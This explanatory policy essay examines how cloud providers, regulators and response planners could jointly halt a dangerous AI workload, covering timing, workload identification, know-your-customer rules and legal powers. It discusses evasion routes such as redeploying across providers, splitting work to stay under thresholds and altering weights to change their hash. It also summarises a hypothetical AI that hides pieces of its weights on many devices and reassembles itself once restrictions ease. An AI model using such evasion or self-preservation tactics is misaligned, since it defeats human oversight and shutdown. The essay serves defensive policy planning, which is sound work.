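If an operator can sign a new contract each time a provider drops the old one, no provider can end the workload alone. The providers have to act together, and quickly enough that the operator has nowhere left to go. Past halts suggest seven steps:

1. Each provider works out which of its accounts and machines run the workload.
2. Somebody with the legal power to do so orders the providers to act, or the providers establish that their contracts allow it.
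3. Each provider blocks new starts, both from the known accounts and from new accounts of the same operator.
4. Each provider stops the copies that are running.
5. Each provider freezes the stored weights, software and keys so that nobody can copy them out.
6. Each provider reports what it stopped, and somebody compares the reports with what they know about the workload.
7. Somebody decides when to lift the block.

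The third step has to come before the fourth or at the same time, because otherwise the workload's control plane may replace the stopped machines. The fifth is just as urgent, because an operator can copy out even a very large model in minutes. Freezing the backups is better than deleting them, since investigators will want the evidence and a customer whose workload was halted by mistake will want its data.

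A complete halt is hard to confirm because a provider can truthfully report that it stopped every account on its list and still miss one that nobody listed. Provider A's records can help provider B find such an account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how providers could help enforce AI rules, notes that providers already measure the data entering and leaving their clusters, and sometimes bill for it. If A's records show that the halted account sent a terabyte to B's network that morning, B should look for the customer that received it.

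The last step, lifting the halt, is easy to get wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising it, and warns that lifting containment too early returns responders to where they started. In one of its examples, an AI system hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when restrictions seem to be easing. Nobody has shown that an AI could do this, but a criminal with a copy on a backup drive could also wait for the restrictions to end. Before lifting a block, officials would want to account for the stored copies, replace any stolen keys and fix whatever made the halt necessary.

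### How long do the providers have?

In a hypothetical case, a workload runs at provider A, and its operator notices a halt immediately and needs two hours to redeploy anywhere else. A acts on the halt order at hour 0, B at hour 4, and C at hour 9 because its lawyers want to read the order first.

| What the providers do | Where the operator goes | When the workload runs after hour 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
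| Each stops only what is running | To B, then back to A | Hours 2 to 4, then from hour 6 | It survives |
| Each imposes a lasting block | To B, then to C | Hours 2 to 4 and 6 to 9, 5 hours in all | It ends at hour 9 |
| Each imposes a lasting block | Straight to C | Hours 2 to 9, 7 hours in all | It ends at hour 9 |
| All impose lasting blocks within 2 hours | Anywhere | Never | It never restarts |

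In the first row, every provider obeys the order, but the halt still fails because A finishes its work before the operator comes back.

With lasting blocks, the slowest provider largely determines the result. If B acted at hour 1 instead of hour 4, an operator who went straight to C would still get seven hours there. If C acted at hour 5 instead of hour 9, that operator would get only three. Whoever coordinates the halt should spend most of their effort on the provider likely to act last.

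The providers must all act before the workload can redeploy. They would have only about 15 minutes to stop the small company with the 14-gigabyte model. Withdrawing Fable took four to five hours after the directive arrived, even though only one developer had to agree. A workload that needs 1,000 scarce accelerators might take weeks to return in full, so even slow providers could act in time.

A warning shortens the deadline further. If the operator hears about the halt an hour before A acts, the workload can be running at C by hour 1 and run there for eight hours. With two hours' warning, it can run without interruption until hour 9.

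An active-active workload has no gap to exploit. If it runs equal copies at A, B and C, it keeps two-thirds of its capacity until hour 4 and one-third until hour 9, which adds up to about 4⅓ hours of normal work. If C had enough free machines to take over the full load by hour 2, the total would be about 8⅓ hours. Acting within two hours no longer prevents the workload from running, because it runs until the last provider stops it. All three would have to act at the same moment to end it at once.

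If provider D has not joined the agreement, the operator moves the workload there by hour 2 and keeps it there, so the halt interrupts the workload for two hours. With 100 free accelerators at D, a workload that used 1,000 resumes at a tenth of its capacity, while a model that needs 16 resumes in full.

### Recognising the same workload under another name

B and C can't block a workload they can't find. The account at B probably has a different name from the one at A, and the contents may be encrypted. This is roughly what Heim and colleagues found that providers have to go on, partly from interviews with six of them:

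| Information | Does the provider have it? | How an operator could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet addresses, devices | Yes | False or borrowed details |
| Type and number of machines, hours used | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Changing how the workload runs, probably making it slower |
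| How busy each accelerator is | Some providers do | The same |
| Code, data and weights | Normally not | Providers can't usually inspect these anyway |

B might therefore know that a customer has rented 16 H100s for six days and that they behave like machines serving a language model, without knowing which model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a particular account as "highly feasible", but judged that cutting off a particular model, whoever was running it, was not then possible unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data. Detection may have improved since, but the obstacle is largely that providers promise their customers privacy.

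Software can guess what kind of job a machine is doing. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads of ten different designs, using measurements such as how busy the chips were. Classifying jobs on real clouds would be harder, because researchers ran most of the jobs in such tests themselves, on a few types of hardware. If the software wrongly flagged even 5% of 10,000 innocent AI jobs, the provider's staff would have 500 false alarms to sort through while the operator was redeploying. A correct classification would still identify only the kind of model, which thousands of customers may be using.

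If Provider A can lawfully read the stored files, it can help the others identify the workload by sending them a hash of the weights, a short code that acts as a fingerprint. Provider B could then compare it with the hashes of files its customers have stored. But encrypting the file or changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so this works only against an operator who isn't trying to hide.

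Details outside the file may last longer. The operator may reuse a payment card, an internet address or a domain name. B can also look for customers who rented the same number and type of chips soon after A acted. That search would find the operator, but also anyone else whose work A had just interrupted.

Newer chips could make recognition harder or easier. Some have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where a program can run without the provider being able to read it. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use these areas to prove particular facts about a job while keeping the rest private. A provider might one day require large customers to prove that they are not running a banned model. The technique was not ready for this when they wrote, and an operator could choose a provider that didn't require the proof.

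### Know-your-customer checks

Providers that can't see the model can still find out who is renting the machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes adapting the checks that banks make on their customers. A customer that wanted enough computing to train a frontier model would have to name its directors and owners and state the purpose of the work. The provider would check these details against official registers, keep records, ask about anyone the customer sublet machines to, and report high-risk customers to the government.

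Two parts of the proposal would directly help with a joint halt. Regulators could direct a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Providers would also share information, so B would know if a new customer had already had trouble at A.

The scheme's main weakness is its threshold. Egan and Heim wanted to spare ordinary customers, so they suggested starting at about the computing used to train models such as GPT-4, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates. It would take 16 H100s running at full rated speed about 40 years to perform that many. The scheme would catch somebody training a new frontier model but would probably miss a stolen one that was only answering questions. Egan and Heim say they were mainly concerned with development and left the running of finished models to later work. They also raise the possibility of an AI system trying to rent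 machines for itself, and want providers to check that each customer is a real legal entity, though a human accomplice would pass that check.

Customers could also split their work to stay below the threshold at each provider, as bank customers did by breaking up large sums when banks had to report transactions over $10,000. An AI developer could do a third of its training at each of three providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure how fast a customer uses computing as well as the total. Each provider would then see a cluster big enough to cross the threshold, even though the customer left before crossing it.

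The banks' experience also suggests that a rule achieves little until somebody enforces it. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Such checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim's scheme should cost far less because it would cover only a few very large customers, but extending it to everyone who rents 16 GPUs would eliminate that saving.

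### What American rules require now

The United States has been trying to write such a rule for almost six years. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, and in October 2023 President Biden extended the plan to foreign resellers and to AI training, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explains. The department's January 2024 proposal would have required every American provider to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, it would also have let the department restrict the use of American clouds by particular foreigners or by people in particular countries.

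That second power would have helped with a joint halt, because one decision would have applied to every American provider. But the proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. The entry draws on a copy of the proposal from March 2025.

A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said it wanted to stop foreign companies from getting round limits on American chips by renting the chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements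 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together, including sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the limit by renting 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings. It is much less clear whether the rule would add together 400 H100s rented from each of two unrelated providers.

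The rule matters for joint halts mainly because it gives data centres around the world a reason to learn who their large customers are. Suppliers have to ask, and a data centre that won't answer may not get its chips. But the rule doesn't cover most customers. A model on 16 H100s uses about 2% of the threshold, and a European or American operator is covered only if it is working for one of the restricted companies. The rule is also a licensing system, which is poorly suited to stopping a particular workload at short notice.

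The courts may weaken the US restrictions on remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing wasn't an export. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

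### Who can order a provider to act?

No American law clearly lets an official order every cloud provider to stop a workload because it is dangerous, so officials would have to adapt laws written for other purposes. A court can order providers to disable machines used in a crime, as in the botnet cases, but only after someone gathers evidence and files a case. The president can declare an emergency and forbid American companies to deal with a named foreigner, which would require all three hyperscalers to cut that person off. This is quick but works poorly if the operator is American or unknown. The Commerce Department could write to providers as it wrote to Anthropic about Fable, but the same doubts would arise about whether export law allows this. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't provide the missing authority, since it mostly leaves out companies that only rent out machines.

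Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, but that power doesn't cover a company that only hosts the model. The Digital Services Act sets out how hosting companies must respond to national authorities' orders to remove illegal content, but it's debatable whether a running program counts as content. EU sanctions would bind every provider in the Union, but all 27 governments have to agree to them.

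Britain has broader emergency powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps needed for national security. The Act's definition of an operator is broad and may include some cloud services. In a severe emergency, ministers could also make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These last up to 30 days but lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them. Neither law mentions AI, and nobody knows how a court would treat a provider that refused to comply.

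#### Providers in other countries

A government's order has most effect on a company with its headquarters, staff or money in that government's country. The US government is therefore in the best position to order a halt. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of more than 10 megawatts, and say that American technology companies owned most of them. If the US government orders Amazon to stop a workload, Amazon can probably do so in Dublin and Tokyo too. The same order from the British government to Amazon's British subsidiary may stop only the copies in Britain. Some customers have also protected themselves by contract, as Israel reportedly did with Amazon.

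Governments have little direct power over a provider that has no office, customers or bank account in their country, but they can put pressure on it through its suppliers. Egan and Heim suggest withholding American chips from countries and companies that won't join a common scheme, though they would try diplomacy first. The November rule moves in this direction. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or bans on particular companies. Such threats might persuade a government to join an agreement over several months, but they won't stop a provider's machines within two hours, because the provider already has its chips.

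Two existing arrangements could help to secure backups abroad. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has about 80 member countries, each of which keeps a 24-hour contact point and can ask the others to have data preserved quickly. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let judges and prosecutors send preservation orders directly to providers that serve customers in the Union, even if their headquarters are elsewhere. In an emergency, authorities can demand the data itself within eight hours. But preservation only guarantees that a copy will remain, and doesn't prevent the operator from making another or shut down the machines running the workload.

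The international effort against money laundering is a possible model for a stronger arrangement. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write common standards. It publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them, and banks elsewhere treat those countries with suspicion. Egan and Heim want a similar body for AI computing. If serious providers refused to exchange data with hosts on such a list or sell them capacity, an operator would have fewer places to run a workload. The system would take years to build, and some operators might still find hosts, just as money launderers still find banks.

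### How would the warning reach every provider?

Security teams already have several ways to warn one another. FIRST is a worldwide association of teams that respond to computer attacks. American technology companies share warnings through the IT-ISAC, an industry group, and EU governments run a network of national response teams. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the main American AI developers, has an agreement for sharing information about dangerous capabilities and threats.

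These channels could carry a description of the workload within minutes. But they mostly pass on warnings that members are free to ignore, such as lists of suspicious internet addresses. A joint halt would also need a way for each provider to check that an order was genuine, since a forged one could take a competitor offline on every cloud. Members also tend to be large, well-run companies, and an operator trying to evade a halt would look for a small GPU provider outside these channels.

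At a minimum, each provider could name someone who answers the phone at night and has permission to suspend an account. A government could test this cheaply by sending every provider a harmless workload and timing how long each takes to find it.

### What response plans would ask of providers

Several researchers have begun to plan for an AI system that nobody controls. Gruetzemacher describes two kinds of loss-of-control incident. In an accidental one, interactions among many AI systems escalate beyond human control, much as automated traders can crash a market. In an adversarial one, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

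For accidents, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt share trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. Providers would install kill switches, limit how fast AI systems can act without a person, and restart them in a restricted "safe mode". If the circuit breaker failed, the system would disconnect. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise each step and keep it in place until they have confirmed the threat is gone.

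The steps fall into three classes of severity. Class 0 covers targeted measures at up to about one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters, whole cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 includes cutting electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A joint halt of one customer's workload is hard to classify because it would involve many data centres, which suggests Class 1, but might switch off only a few machines in each and barely affect anyone else. If providers could reliably recognise the machines running the workload, they could stop a widely spread system with Class 0 levels of harm. Otherwise they would have to shut down whole regions to be sure of including the right machines. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out detection and names international coordination as one of the framework's most important omissions.

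Barnett, Scher and Abecassis focus more on the equipment. In an emergency, they would have authorities trace a rogue AI to particular machines, for instance through its internet address, and switch them off. To stop the system from spreading, cloud providers, financial services and online job sites would check their customers' identities, or at least confirm that they were human. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to data-centre controls, such as switches that cut off the chips, but they say software that monitors what the chips are doing lacks even a working prototype. Heim and colleagues likewise found that providers can easily turn machines off but can't easily tell which ones to target.

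Gruetzemacher also summarises work by RAND, an American research organisation, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Two RAND reports from 2025 focus on preparing institutions and coordinating the companies and agencies that would respond, which would presumably mean agreeing on contacts and procedures with providers beforehand. Apollo's playbook is more specific and sorts incidents into types. A third RAND study looks at last resorts, including shutting down the internet and releasing "digital vermin", programs that would spread quickly and compete with a rogue AI for computing power. Providers would have to accept these programs on their machines, and the study's author was unsure that they would outcompete the AI.

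These plans give useful guidance on what to do with a machine once somebody has found it, but much less on how a dozen competing companies would find the same workload and stop it within an hour or two of each other.

### Objections to joint halts

A mistaken halt would do more damage if every provider joined in. Railway needed about eight hours to recover from a suspension that Google had quickly reversed. A company that has paid for a second provider as protection would lose both at once in a joint halt.

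Providers could reduce the damage by pausing machines instead of deleting them. A paused virtual machine saves its memory to disk and can later continue from the same point, although not every GPU machine supports this. The order could also expire after, say, 24 hours unless an independent reviewer confirmed it. Neither precaution helps the operator much, since the workload stops either way. An innocent customer would still lose a day, and the government that gave the order ought to pay for it.

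A halt is harder to carry out when a hospital or bank depends on the same account. For example, a software company might run an AI agent and a hospital's appointment system under one account, so suspending it would stop both. If the provider can tell the two apart, it should stop only the agent's machines and revoke only the agent's credentials. If it can't, Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion is a reasonable guide. Under this rule, officials should use a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much harm as the measure would cause. Stopping an AI that was emptying bank accounts might justify a day of cancelled appointments, but stopping one that was sending spam would not.

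Gruetzemacher adds that hospitals, food suppliers and power companies should prepare to work through a shutdown, partly because officials would then be more willing to order one. Critics of central power may find that willingness alarming, because anyone who can remove an AI system from every cloud in an hour can also remove a newspaper or an opposition party. Parler's critics and supporters would disagree about whether it was more like the AI system or more like the newspaper or party.

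The usual safeguards are a judge's approval, a narrow definition of what officials can halt, and publication afterwards. Getting a judge's approval takes time, and the providers in the timing example have only two hours. One compromise is to let an official order a short pause and require a judge to approve anything longer. Avoiding a central register of what every customer runs would also help. Heim and colleagues would generally leave detailed records with the providers and have them hand over information only when the law requires it. These safeguards depend largely on the government respecting its courts, which is a good reason to keep the power to halt workloads small.

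Competition law is a more manageable problem. If rival providers agreed among themselves to refuse a customer, a court might treat it as an illegal boycott, but a government order would remove most of that risk. Even comparing customer lists could be risky. Egan and Heim note that American regulators have said that sharing information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns if it is properly designed. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. A 2015 US law specifically protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only briefly, so providers can't be sure it will protect them in an emergency.

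Providers will also worry about being sued, as Amazon was by Parler within a day of suspending it. A law could protect providers that follow an official order in good faith, but it shouldn't protect those that carelessly suspend the wrong customer, or they would have little reason to check that they had the right one.

Finally, a halt has to be kept secret until it happens, which is hard when many companies know about it. If 30 providers each have a 2% chance of leaking the plan, there is a 45% chance that at least one does. A customer that hears of the plan can move its data before anyone acts, as Unit 8200 reportedly did. Officials could tell providers in advance how such orders work but name the target only when it is time to act. Providers would then have to act together, because the customer could move to any provider that was still reading the order. The customer would also have no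 chance to object until its machines had stopped, so it should get a hearing within a day or two, and the public should eventually see the order.
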